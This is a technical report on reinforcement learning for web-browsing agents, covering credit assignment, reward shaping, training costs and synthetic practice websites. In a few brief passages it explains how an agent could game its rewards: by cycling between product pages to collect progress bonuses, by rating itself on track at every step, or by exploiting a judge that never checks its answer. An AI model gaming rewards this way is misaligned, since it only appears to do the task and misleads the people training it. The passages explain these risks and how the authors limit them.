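Suppose the agent solves the AirPods task in 13 steps. It opens Apple's site, clicks "Support" by mistake, scrolls down the support page twice and goes back. The other eight steps lead to both prices and a correct answer. The judge accepts the answer, so all 13 actions get a weight of 1, including the four in the detour. After the update, the model is a little more likely to click "Support" when it sees Apple's home page.

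The mistake may even be reinforced more than the good steps. As with the "Compare" button, a success pushes the logit of a chosen action up by 1 minus its probability. If the model clicks "Support" on 30% of its visits to the home page, that click gets a push of 0.7, while a correct click that the model already makes 90% of the time gets only 0.1.

Other attempts eventually correct this. Suppose that 40% of the attempts that visit the support page succeed, compared with 50% of the others, because the detour uses up steps. The average push on "Support" is then 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.021, so REINFORCE does discourage the detour. But the push varies from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of 0.30, about 14 times the size of the average. It takes roughly 200 attempts that reach this page for the typical error in the estimated average to shrink to the size of the average itself.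 Credit assignment is therefore mostly a matter of how many attempts are needed. REINFORCE finds the right direction on average, and finer methods try to find it with fewer attempts.

### How small slips add up

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, completes 51% of 13-step tasks (0.95 to the power of 13) and 21% of 30-step tasks. At 98% per step, the figures are 77% and 55%. Small improvements in single steps matter a lot on long tasks, but one reward at the end gives little information about any single step.

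In the 95% example, a failed 13-step attempt contains 1.3 slips on average, so about 90% of its steps were right. Success-only REINFORCE discards the attempt. With a baseline, as in GRPO, the attempt gets a negative weight and all 13 steps become less likely, even if the only mistake was in the final answer. Successful attempts make the same good steps more likely again, so the effect cancels out over many attempts, but in a group of five it often doesn't.

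Real agents can sometimes recover from a slip. In *BranPO*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching a text collection. They cut off each rollout just before the final answer and sampled 32 new endings from that point. Counting a question as solved if any ending was right raised the score by 10% to 25% over a single ending. The same history can therefore end in success or failure depending on the last few actions, and judging the history alone would miss this.

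Other mistakes lead the agent into a loop. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures of several agents on WebArena and found that in 42% to 49% of them, the agent got stuck in a loop partway through. The step that entered the loop is the useful one to learn from, but the training signal also covers the good steps before it and every repetition after it.

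### Removing steps that did nothing

The *WebGym* filter skips steps that leave the screenshot unchanged, which removes some of the waste, such as a click that missed its button. Test success was 33.0% without the filter and 34.5% with it. This difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points, so the filter may not have helped. It would also miss the "Support" detour, because each page looked different from the one before. On a page with a moving banner, it would miss even a click that had no effect, because the screenshot changes anyway.

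Zhao and colleagues check for wasted steps when a correct attempt took more steps than the average correct attempt at the same question. They go back to the model's second-to-last response and sample a new ending. If the new ending reaches the right answer in fewer steps, the extra step gets no weight in the update. Removing this check lowered their agent's average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the given and correct answers, from 54.6 to 53.7.

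Some remedies act on whole attempts. The shorter step limits in *WebGym* discard the successes with the longest detours. Yang and colleagues do not divide an attempt's weight by its number of steps, which preserves the signal from long tasks but gives a detour the same weight as the steps around it.

### Critics

A critic is a second model that estimates, from the history so far, how likely the attempt is to succeed. The trainer can credit each step with the change in that estimate, which is called temporal-difference credit. If the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.35 when the agent opens the support page and returns to 0.50 when it goes back, the click gets a credit of −0.15 and going back gets +0.15, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

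If the critic were perfect, the average change would equal the action's advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm for training with a critic, combines these changes with the clipping that GRPO also uses. ByteDance used PPO with a critic to train UI-TARS-2 (2025), an agent that operates computers from screenshots.

But a critic has to learn from the same single reward. Wang, Gooding and colleagues train one by labelling every step of a successful attempt 1 and every step of a failed attempt 0. The "Support" click in the example therefore gets a 1, and the critic needs many attempts to average out the mistake. When they relied on one-step differences alone, their agent's success rate fell from about 31% at the start to about 25% in the early rounds, then recovered to about 37%. The version that mixed these differences with the eventual outcome reached 43.0%.

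### Rewards for progress, and when they are safe

A trainer can reward the agent for visible progress instead of estimating its chance of success, but these rewards are easy to get wrong. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 every time it opens a product page and 1 for solving the task. It can then earn 2.4 by switching between the two AirPods pages for 24 steps, which is more than it earns for solving the task.

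Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), a number that stands for how far along the agent is. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and the agent is simply paid for the change in potential. If the potential falls by 0.15 on the way into the support page, it rises by 0.15 on the way out, so going in circles earns nothing.

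Over a whole rollout, the additions nearly all cancel, because the potential of each situation between the first and last is added once and subtracted once. This leaves the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the potential is zero once a rollout is over, every rollout from the same start gets the same total addition, −Φ(start), so the additions cannot change which policy is best. With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way.

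Wang, Gooding and colleagues reproduce a related proof by Eric Wiewiora. If Q(s, a) is the long-run value of action a in situation s, shaping changes it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action doesn't change. The proof fails if the bonus depends on the action or on how often the agent has visited a page.

If REINFORCE credits each step with all the reward that follows it and γ = 1, safe shaping leaves the average update unchanged. The step's credit is R − Φ(s), the task reward minus a baseline that depends only on what happened before the action. Shaping can therefore reduce noise, but it cannot on average make the agent prefer a step because of the progress it made. To credit a step for its own progress, the trainer has to stop counting rewards after one or a few steps, and that credit is only as good as the potential.

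### Milestones

MiRA, a system that Wang, Gooding and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, makes this trade. Its agent reads the code of web pages as text instead of looking at screenshots, and it works on WebArena's self-hosted sites. Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into milestones, usually four. If the task is to find the total of an invoice, the milestones are opening the invoices section, searching for the invoice number, opening the invoice and identifying the total.

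Gemini also checks after each step which milestones the agent has reached. These checks become a progress score between 0 and 1. If the agent reaches the second of four milestones at step 4 and the third at step 8, its progress is 0.5 at step 4, 0.625 at step 6 and 0.75 at step 8. A model called the potential critic learns to predict this score from the history, using only successful attempts. During training, each step earns 0.3 times the change in predicted progress, in addition to the task reward.

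This resembles potential-based shaping, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply. The added reward leaves out the discount factor, and the critic that estimates final success learns from the task reward alone. Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the 0.3 by experiment.

With a 12-billion-parameter model, MiRA solved 43.0% of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite. WebRL's method, with the same model, warm start and six rounds of practice, solved 35.1%. With so few tasks, the standard error of that gap is about 5 points. The evidence is stronger on the full set of 812 tasks, where MiRA solved 30.4% and WebRL's method solved 24.0%, a gap of nearly three standard errors. With an 8-billion-parameter model, MiRA's advantage was smaller, 41.2% against 38.8%.

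Milestones also introduce errors. Of the attempts that reached every milestone, 79% had succeeded. Only 60% of successful attempts reached every milestone, because an agent can take a valid route that Gemini's milestones don't cover. Progress rewards then favour Gemini's route over the agent's.

Success also depended on the weight given to the progress reward. In a smaller experiment, the success rate was 30.9% with the task reward alone, 36.4% with a progress weight of 0.3 and 25.5% with a weight of 0.8, so too high a weight was worse than no progress reward.

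The kinds of failure also changed, with the rate of getting stuck falling from about 33% after the warm start to 21% after MiRA's training, while the rate of stopping with a wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang, Gooding and colleagues attribute part of this to the judge that sets the task reward, which often checks whether the agent reached the right page without checking its answer. Milestones can help an agent reach the end of more tasks, but training it to answer correctly still depends on the judge. Milestones also don't help on tasks where the agent never reaches the first one.

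### Credit for the information a step found

When a task has a known answer, the trainer can measure progress without milestones. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains text-based search agents this way. After each search or page visit, it measures how likely a frozen copy of the original model is to write the correct answer, given everything found so far. A step earns credit if it raises that likelihood.

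The measure is the gap d, the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant, 0.1 in training. A step that changes the gap from d to d′ earns log(d / d′), so halving the gap earns about 0.69. If the log-probability part falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the step earns 0.41. The same drop from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02, because the model is still far from the answer. As with potentials, the intermediate gaps cancel when the credits are summed over a rollout, so extra searches that find nothing add nothing.

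A search often helps only when the agent opens one of the results. Tao and colleagues therefore give each step a weighted average of the credits from that step and the next two. They add this average to the ordinary GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.2. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they average over all the tokens in a rollout, so each step of a long rollout gets less weight.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the method scored 35.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed document collection, compared with 30.0% for GRPO. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 42.6%, compared with 36.4%. The method adds little computation, since the frozen model only has to score the answer after each step. Results again depended on the weight. As it rose through four settings, the 4-billion model's score went from 33.6% to 35.6%, then fell to 34.5% and 31.1%. Looking too many steps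 ahead cut the score to 28.9%, below plain GRPO. Each figure comes from a single training run, so only the larger differences mean much.

The measure requires a known answer, so it can't be used for most web tasks, including nearly all of those in *WebGym*. It also works best when the answer is a short name or number. A page irrelevant to the question could earn credit just because it contains the right year.

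*ICA* (Pang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual steps without using the answer's text. Its agents see web pages as images, as visual web agents do, but they only search and fetch pages and never click or type. For each page found in a group of rollouts, the trainer takes the success rate of the rollouts that found it and subtracts the success rate of those that didn't. If three of five rollouts found a page and two of them succeeded, while both of the others failed, the page scores 2/3 − 0 = 0.67. Search and fetch steps that brought in a page from the top-scoring 10% get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The task reward goes only to the final answer.

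An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 69.9% of 103 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, compared with 60.2% when trained on the outcome alone. The difference is ten questions, or about 1.5 standard errors. In a separate check, Pang and colleagues gave the model only some of the pages from a rollout and asked it to answer. It was right 71.0% of the time with the highest-scoring pages, 58.2% with random ones and 50.2% with the lowest-scoring, so higher-scoring pages were more useful.

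The scores still measure association rather than cause, so a page that only strong attempts reach gets credit even if the answer came from somewhere else. If all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, no page can receive credit, and the search steps get no signal on the hard tasks where it would be most useful.

Pang and colleagues also reduce the penalty for a wrong answer as the attempt gets longer. An attempt that used a quarter of its token limit gets −0.5 instead of −1, and one that used all of it gets 0. This avoids discouraging thorough searches, but it could teach the agent to keep going when it should stop.

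The method would be hard to apply to an agent that clicks. The method identifies information by web address, and on a shopping site the same address can show different products depending on the filters the agent has set.

### Judging every step

A judge can rate each step of a task that has no stored answer. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, do this for text agents that work with software tools rather than websites. A 27-billion-parameter model reads the task, up to five earlier steps and the step in question, and labels it on three scales:

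- progress, worth +0.5 if the step moved the task forward, 0 if it didn't and −0.6 if it undid something
- use of earlier information, worth +0.3 if good and −0.6 if the step contradicts what the agent has already seen
- compliance with the task, which adds nothing but sets a ceiling of −0.2 for a minor breach and −0.9 for a serious one

The step's credit is the highest positive score plus the lowest negative one, capped at the ceiling. In Zhong and colleagues' example, an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It removes the song from one playlist but overlooks another it had already seen, so the step gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Simple programs also look for error messages and cap the credit of a step that caused one at −0.1.

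The trainer then subtracts the group's average credit from each step's credit and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. On one benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model's credit averaged 0.27 per step early in training. A detour with a credit of 0 would get about −0.27 from this subtraction, even in a successful attempt. When all the rollouts in a group fail, the method can still give every step a signal, while GRPO gives none and ICA gives none to the search and fetch steps.

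Averaged over three benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 50.4, against 46.3 for GRPO, and the 9-billion-parameter agent scored 65.1, against 55.2. The judge is far from reliable. On 400 steps it agreed with another AI's labels 74.2% of the time, which would mean about three disagreements in a 13-step attempt, and nobody checked how often the other AI was right. Also showing the judge five later steps helped when the judge saw only the agent's actions, but made the trained agent worse when the judge also saw the agent's reasoning.

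*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a short assessment before each action of whether it is on track, which counts as a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. An agent that rated itself on track at each of 30 steps would collect 3.0, three times the reward for success. To limit this, the trainer ignores the assessments for the first 40 updates, phases them in, and withdraws them again at the end.

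On WebShop, a simulated online shop that the agent reads as text, a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for its assessments reached 78.1%, compared with 71.9% for GRPO. An agent that wrote the assessments without being rewarded for them reached 77.3%, so most of the gain there came from writing them. In a household simulation, the reward added more, raising success from 91.4% to 96.9%.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions*, have the agent state what it believes about its situation, such as that a key is in a certain box, and reward it if later observations confirm the belief. Their 1.5-billion-parameter agent beat GRPO by up to 20.4 points on text versions of household and shopping tasks, and matched GRPO's final score with less than half the training. Confirmed beliefs are harder to fake than self-praise. However, the researchers have to list the possible beliefs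 in advance, which is practical for a simulated house but not for 127,000 websites.

### Trying the ending again

The most direct way to find out which step mattered is to change it and see whether the result changes. Zhao and colleagues cut off a finished rollout near its end and sample new endings until one has the opposite result. If none does, they cut further back. They keep only the endings that changed the result and pair each with the original, which gives a success and a failure from the same history.

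The shared history then gets the average reward of its endings, and each ending gets its own reward. In the AirPods task, one ending might compare both prices while another leaves one out. The update would make the first answer more likely and the second less likely, without penalizing the eleven or twelve good steps before them for the bad answer.

On harder question sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method reached an average F1 of 55.6, compared with 52.8 with GRPO. In the household simulation, with up to 50 steps, success was 93.6% against 77.6%. Training took about as long as with the other methods. The method needs no judge for single steps and no potential function, so it adds no new source of wrong labels. Because it starts from the end, it favours late steps and assigns credit less precisely to early wrong turns.

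Restoring an intermediate step is easy in text search, because only the history has to be restored. A browser session also includes a basket, half-filled forms and a login, and the trainer cannot rewind a live shop to step 11. It would have to repeat the first ten steps, with no guarantee that the site would respond the same way. Recorded or synthetic sites, such as those of Kar and colleagues, would suit the method much better.

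### Do denser rewards beat one reward at the end?

The table lists the gain of each method over training without it, in points on the method's own test.

| Method | Source | What the agent works with | What the trainer adds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged-screenshot filter | Bai and colleagues | Screenshots of live sites | Nothing | 1.5 |
| MiRA, 12B | Wang, Gooding and colleagues | Page code from self-hosted sites | Milestones written and checked by Gemini, second critic | 7.9 |
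| TRACE, 4B | Tao and colleagues | Text search | Known answers, frozen model | 5.6 |
| ICA, 8B | Pang and colleagues | Search and page images, no clicking | Matching of pages across rollouts | 9.7 |
| ProCAP, 4B | Zhong and colleagues | Text-based software tools | Judge call for every step | 4.1 |
| BranPO, 7B | Zhao and colleagues | Text search | Extra endings | 2.8 |
| Self-assessment, 4B | Wang, Wu and colleagues | Text version of a shop | The agent's own verdicts | 6.2 |
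| Confirmed beliefs, 1.5B | Tang and colleagues | Text versions of a house and a shop | List of possible beliefs | up to 20.4 |

The designers of each method reported these gains themselves, and methods tend to do worse when others test them. Zhong and colleagues tested two rival ways of crediting steps on their 4-billion-parameter model, and both scored below plain GRPO. Zhao and colleagues reran three branching methods. Two scored below plain GRPO, and the third only matched it.

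GiGPO compares what different rollouts did from an identical situation, and its results depend heavily on the setting. It beat GRPO by 13 points in the household simulation, where situations recur, but lost to GRPO at both model sizes in the tests by Tao and colleagues. It would probably struggle on live sites too, because their screenshots seldom repeat exactly.

Most of these comparisons give each method the same number of attempts, but not the same total budget. MiRA's agent made no more rounds of attempts than its rival, but Gemini checked the milestones after every step, and the potential critic was trained separately on attempts at 1,237 tasks. ProCAP needs 13 judge calls for a 13-step attempt instead of one. None of the comparisons gave the plain agent the same money to spend on more attempts. Zhao and colleagues come closest, with similar training times, and their gain is the smallest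 among the methods tested on text agents. Step-level credit therefore helps for a given number of attempts, at least with text, but its advantage at equal cost is unproven.

The best evidence for agents that act from screenshots is older. *DigiRL*, a phone agent trained with learned value estimates, beat filtered cloning by about 9 points on shopping tasks. The two methods differed in how they chose training data as well as how they assigned credit to steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much the value estimates alone helped.

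*WebGym* already contains most of what a test on websites would need. Its judge checks each fact in a task's rubric against the screenshots, so the share of facts confirmed so far could serve as a potential. In the AirPods task, this share would stay flat while the agent was on the support page and rise when the first price came into view. The agent would be rewarded for seeing the price, not for reporting it, so the final reward would still have to depend on whether the answer was right.

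## How many attempts does the training need, and how can they be made cheaper?

Better credit assignment may let an agent learn from fewer attempts, but the main training runs on live websites have used tens of thousands. The training curves in *WebGym*, by Bai and colleagues, run to roughly 36,000 to 42,000 attempts. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 attempts at 2,200 tasks, using about 300 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 GPUs.

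The judge, GPT-4.1, adds about $545 to the cost of a typical run by Yang and colleagues, or 1.3 cents for each of the 43,200 calls. There are fewer calls than attempts because an attempt that ends without an answer automatically scores zero. At $4 per GPU-hour, the GPUs cost $1,200, so the judge accounts for nearly a third of the total.

The compute needed per attempt varies widely between projects. In *WEBSERV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on self-hosted copies of websites, using mainly the text of the pages. The table converts the published figures to GPU-hours per 1,000 attempts.

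| Source | Model size | Published figure | GPU-hours per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kar and colleagues | 8B | 1,024 attempts in 28 minutes on 8 B200s | 3.6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4B | 54,000 attempts in 300 hours on B200s | 5.6 |
| Bai and colleagues | 8B | 1,800 attempts in 30 minutes on 24 H100s, without learning | 6.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | 4B | 200 attempts in 12 minutes on 64 H200s | 64 |

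The chips differ in speed and the attempts differ in length, so only the large gap is meaningful. The figure for *WEBSERV* probably includes a lot of idle hardware time.

### Why collecting attempts is slow

The steps of an attempt have to happen in order, because each page depends on the previous action. Once the attempts are complete, the GPUs can process many steps at once for the learning update. Bai and colleagues report that collecting attempts usually takes far longer than learning from them, largely because running browsers is demanding.

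Browsers run on CPUs and the model runs on GPUs, so the bottleneck depends on how much of each a project has. With 24 GPUs, the *WebGym* system collected 1,800 attempts in 48.6 minutes on 64 CPUs and in about 30 minutes on 128. Adding CPUs beyond 128 barely helped, because the browsers were waiting for the model.

The synthetic sites of Kar and colleagues respond about ten times faster than before, but their training as a whole became only 30–40% faster. Waiting for the browser must therefore have taken roughly a quarter to two fifths of the original training time, and the model's computation and the learning updates took the rest.

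Making fewer calls to the model speeds up each attempt. Yang and colleagues let the model put several actions in one response. For example, it can click a search box, type a query and press Enter in a single response, which saves two rounds of waiting. Shorter inputs also reduce compute. When they gave the model two recent screenshots instead of one, the compute for a training run rose from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours, with no consistent gain in success.

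### Keeping browsers and GPUs busy

The simplest way to run many browsers is in lockstep. Each browser loads a page, and once the slowest has finished, the GPUs process all the screenshots together. If 255 pages load in 2 seconds and one takes 20, the step takes 20 seconds for all 256 browsers. Some systems wait only at the end of each attempt, but then a browser that finishes in 5 steps sits idle while another takes 30. In both cases, the CPUs and GPUs alternate between overload and idleness.

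The *WebGym* system runs attempts asynchronously, so each proceeds at its own pace. The GPUs can process a browser's screenshot as soon as it is ready, and when one attempt ends, another starts. On 64 CPUs, the lockstep version took 264 minutes to collect 1,800 attempts averaging 13.2 steps each, 5.4 times as long as the asynchronous version.

The system also keeps separate queues for different browser operations. Bai and colleagues illustrate why with an example in which 180 attempts start at once on CPUs that can load 60 pages a second. With a single queue, the first 60 pages are ready after one second, but their screenshots wait behind the other 120 page loads, so the GPUs are idle for more than three seconds. With separate queues, the CPUs divide their time between loading pages and taking screenshots, and the first 15 screenshots are ready after two seconds. When 64 CPUs ran 256 browsers,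 the separate queues also greatly reduced the share of attempts that crashed.

*WebGym* still stopped collecting attempts while the model learned. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai and colleagues removed this pause. Browsers stay open between rounds, and the system sends them the updated model while attempts are in progress. They also kept screenshots out of the workers' shared memory, because screenshots from hundreds of attempts would overflow it onto much slower disks. The new system collected and trained on about 3,100 attempts an hour, compared with 1,050 to 1,300 for the old one. At those rates, 42,000 attempts take under 14 hours instead of 32 to 40.

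The drawback of this speed is that the model keeps changing while attempts are under way. By the time the trainer uses an action, the model has typically been updated once or twice since producing it. Bai and colleagues limited this lag to two updates and measured an average of about 1.5.

The usual correction is the clipped probability ratio that GRPO already uses, but the lag can push the ratio past the clipping limit before training on the new batch begins. Suppose a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.50 when the agent produced it, and other updates have since raised it to 0.65. The ratio is already 1.3, so a trainer with a limit of 1.2 would ignore the token.

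Bai and colleagues therefore split the ratio in two:

current / original = (current / start of this update) × (start of this update / original)

They apply the limit only to the first factor, which starts at 1 for every token. The second factor, 1.3 in the example, still corrects for the token's age. Without the split, the trainer hit the limit about twice as often and the training reward rose much more slowly. *MintAct* (2026), which trains visual agents in several kinds of digital environment, controls the lag by sending out the new model after a fixed number of training steps.

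The faster system did not produce a visibly worse agent when trained with GRPO, which learns from failures as well as successes. That agent reached 45.4%, against 42.9% for *WebGym*, a lead of little more than one standard error. On medium tasks the lead was larger, 34.3% against 24.1%, or about two standard errors. With a success-only rule, the faster system fell short of *WebGym*'s 42.9%.

### When websites block the agent

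Bai and colleagues found that live websites blocked a growing share of attempts during the *WebGym* run, because some sites reject frequent requests from the same server. Such blocking is likely because about half of the tasks are on 20 websites, so 42,000 attempts put roughly 1,000 on each of these sites. At 13 steps per attempt, each site receives more than 13,000 actions within a day or two.

A blocked attempt uses browser and GPU time and teaches the agent nothing useful. The *WebGym* list of sites to avoid prevents some of this waste, but each site on the list makes the practice less varied. Yang and colleagues filtered more strictly and did so before training, removing tasks on obscure or unstable websites, near-duplicates and tasks that overlapped with their benchmarks. This helped reduce the 292,000 *WebGym* tasks to 2,200. During training, their system retries failed page loads,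 gives up on an attempt after ten minutes, and can blacklist sites that repeatedly fail to connect.

Blocking also affects test scores. For their official benchmark results, Yang and colleagues used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs. They also examined 100 failures by hand from runs without that service, and 51 were due to access or environment problems. An agent's score on live websites therefore depends partly on whether the sites block its browser.

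Some developers can't train on live sites. Lu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, report that company legal constraints ruled out large-scale automated visits to commercial websites, whose terms of service restrict such visits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training puts load on other people's servers and say they limited the rate of visits.

### Recorded and synthetic websites

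Weblica runs reinforcement learning on its recorded and synthetic sites instead of the live web. To make a recording, a 32-billion-parameter model carries out a task on the real site. The system then replays the session and compares failed requests with the stored ones to identify what changes between visits.

Kar and colleagues kept a recording only if the model also completed the task offline. This check removes broken environments, but also every task that the 32-billion-parameter model couldn't solve. A recording can answer only requests similar to those it contains, so an agent that takes an unusual route may reach a dead end that the real site doesn't have.

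To find skills for the synthetic sites to cover, the researchers had the same model attempt the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. GPT-5.2 then examined the screenshots and listed the skills involved, such as opening a dropdown menu. This produced 19,721 narrow skills, which the researchers combined into 144 groups. The coding agent Claude Code wrote a website for each chosen skill or group, with a topic drawn at random from 1,160 options and a visual style from 961. Without these random draws, the sites looked much alike. Claude Code also wrote at least ten tasks per site and checked its work by taking screenshots.

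After training, the average success rate on three live benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 35.6%. One of them, WebTailBench, tests less common web tasks. In a separate comparison, Kar and colleagues trained on one type of site at a time.

| Benchmark | Before training | Recorded sites only | Synthetic sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 35.3% | 39.2% |
| DeepShop | 24.1% | 35.8% | 34.2% |
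| WebTailBench | 21.8% | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| Average | 24.8% | 33.8% | 35.6% |

Training on synthetic sites alone gave the same scores as the headline result. Kar and colleagues tried several mixtures of synthetic sites and recordings and found no further improvement, so the recordings appear to have added nothing to the best result. This is surprising because recordings look exactly like the real web. Synthetic sites may have helped more because the agent can move around them freely and they cover skills more evenly.

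The advantage of synthetic sites is less certain than the overall gain. It averages 1.8 points and is largest on Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark that supplied the list of skills. The coding agent wrote practice material for the kinds of action that benchmark requires, though it didn't copy the benchmark's websites. The 3.3-point advantage on WebTailBench is better evidence, because that benchmark had no role in the design.

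The table also doesn't show that practice on synthetic sites is enough. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained on 51,700 successful demonstrations, apparently on real websites (the section on learning from demonstrations separates the two stages). Practice on synthetic sites may work well mainly for a model already trained on real ones.

Synthetic sites remain much easier than real ones even after training. On 250 synthetic sites held out from training, the trained agent solved 70.6% of tasks, twice its score on the live benchmarks. The synthetic sites have no server, so a shopping basket or login exists only in the browser's storage, and nothing on the site changes unless the agent changes it. The sites also lack most of the obstacles that make live sites unreliable, so an agent trained on them gets little practice with blocked or half-loaded pages.

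*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a closer imitation of real websites, in which a coding agent rebuilds a site from screenshots as a working copy that can be reset after each attempt. The system then derives tasks and automatic judges from the copy.

Generated sites can also contain bugs. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) warns that a defect in a site can look like a mistake by the agent, as when the agent correctly clicks a "Save" button that does nothing. With GRPO, a bug that defeats every attempt only wastes computing time. A bug that affects only some routes is more harmful because training then discourages a correct route. The paper proposes verifying each site before training and basing rewards on changes in its stored data.

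### A separate copy of the site for every attempt

Self-hosted websites can have a real server and database, but attempts that share a server interfere with each other. If one agent has to cancel an order and another has to look up its status, the first may cause the second to fail. *AMBER* (2026), a method for training web agents on long tasks, therefore gives each attempt its own browser session and its own copy of the site.

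Docker, the standard tool for packaging a server with its software, makes copies that are large and slow to start. A copy of WebArena's shop takes 9 seconds to start and uses 6.78 GiB of disk space. In *WEBSERV*, Lu and colleagues instead used Incus with a storage system that divides files into small blocks. All copies share the original blocks, and the system duplicates a block only when an attempt changes it. Docker duplicates whole files, so changing one entry in a large database can require copying the entire database file.

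The new copies start in 1.8 seconds and take 28 MiB of disk space each, so two hundred of them need about 5.5 GiB instead of more than 1,300 GiB. Each uses slightly more memory than a Docker copy, 1.74 GiB against 1.63 GiB. Lu and colleagues ran more than 200 at once on a machine with 1,024 GiB of memory. They say that the design scales to thousands, but at 1.74 GiB each, fewer than 600 would fit in that machine's memory.

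*WEBSERV* also saves time between steps by taking its next observation once none of the page's network requests has been active for a short period, such as half a second. Many systems instead wait a fixed number of seconds after each action, which is too long for fast pages and too short for slow ones.

The training results are less impressive than the engineering. Reinforcement learning raised a 4-billion-parameter agent from 54.1% to 57.3% on 110 tasks, a gain of three or four tasks that could easily be due to chance. If each of the 99 training steps took the reported 12 minutes, the run used nearly 1,300 GPU-hours. Copies that use few resources remove one obstacle to training, but they can't make each attempt more informative.

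### Using each attempt more than once

Training on a completed attempt again requires no browser or judge. But in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, two passes over each batch worked better than one or three.

Three passes over the same batch overshoot because each pass reinforces the same chance patterns. If most of the successful attempts in a batch happened to start by scrolling down, every pass would make scrolling more likely, even though it made no difference to success. Three fresh batches would favour different irrelevant habits, so their errors would partly cancel.

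Taking three small updates instead of one triples the useful part of the change, whether the trainer reuses one batch or collects three fresh ones. The random part also triples with reuse, but with fresh batches it grows only by √3, or about 1.7. Reuse therefore moves the model further without making the direction more reliable.

Limiting each token's ratio only partly solves this problem. Yang and colleagues stop raising a token's probability after an increase of 28%, but the agent writes about 300 tokens per step. If each became 1% more likely, the whole response would become about 20 times as likely. The model can therefore drift far from the one that produced the attempts even if every token stays within its limit. The rewards and group averages in the batch then reflect the earlier model's performance rather than the current model's.

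The best number of passes probably depends on the learning rate, since one pass with a larger step has about the same effect as two passes with smaller steps. Yang and colleagues list only one learning rate for this model, so two passes may not be best at other rates.

### Shorter attempts

Developers also save money by limiting the length of attempts, since an attempt with half as many steps costs roughly half as much. Yang and colleagues trained their agent for 90 iterations with at most 15 steps per attempt, then for 50 iterations with at most 30. They compared this curriculum with three fixed limits, starting from the same model each time.

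| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| 15 | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| 30 | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 65.1% |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

The 10-step limit hurt performance most on the two benchmarks with longer tasks. A much larger model from the same family took an average of 11.5 steps on Online-Mind2Web and 14.2 on DeepShop, but only 8.0 on WebVoyager. An agent that must stop after 10 steps gets little practice at tasks that need more.

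Starting with a limit of 30 steps was no better than staying at 15, and it took far more computation. Yang and colleagues suggest that the medium limit stabilises early exploration, when a weak agent would spend the extra steps wandering. In *WebGym*, the shorter of two sets of limits also worked better, for similar reasons. But *WebGym*'s learning rule ignored failed attempts, whereas GRPO discourages attempts that run out of steps.

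The evidence for the curriculum itself is weaker. Its average lead over the fixed 15-step limit is 2.3 points, about one standard error. The curriculum ran for 140 iterations in total, and Yang and colleagues don't state whether the fixed-limit runs had as many. If those runs stopped at 90, extra training could explain the lead. A developer with a small budget could reasonably stop after the 15-step stage.

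The learning rule also affects the length of attempts. Standard GRPO for multi-step tasks divides each attempt's weight by its number of steps. In *AsyncWebRL*, failed attempts averaged 12.5 steps at the start of training and successful ones 5.1, so each action in a typical success had 2.4 times the weight of one in a typical failure. Training therefore only weakly discouraged long failures, and the agent's attempts grew longer. Its running memory also grew, because it added an entry at nearly every step.

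Bai and colleagues replaced the number of steps with a constant, 10, and the agent learned to finish in fewer steps with shorter responses, while test success stayed about the same. By the end of training, each iteration took 18–19% less time than at the start, compared with 4–5% less under the standard rule.

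## How do the gains compare with better prompting and repeated attempts?

Training a web agent on its own attempts takes hundreds of GPU-hours. A developer can instead rewrite the agent's prompt in an afternoon, change how much of the earlier steps the model sees, or let the agent try each task several times, all without updating the model's parameters. Training is worth the compute only if it improves the agent's results more than these changes do.

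### A prompt that helped only after training

*WebGym* compared two prompts. The official prompt, from the developers of Qwen3-VL, requires only the command and a short sentence about the next action. The memory prompt adds the running memory, which the model may extend but not change. It also requires a list of subtasks, each marked finished or unfinished, and the current subtask. In the AirPods task, the model would mark finding the first price as finished and give finding the second as its current subtask.

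| Prompt | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 27.4% | 31.5% | 4.1 |
| Memory | 26.2% | 34.5% | 8.3 |

Both agents trained on the task mix biased towards hard tasks. Before training, the memory prompt gave no benefit. Bai and colleagues say the official prompt had a head start because Qwen's developers had used it when they trained the model on web data. After training, the memory prompt was ahead.

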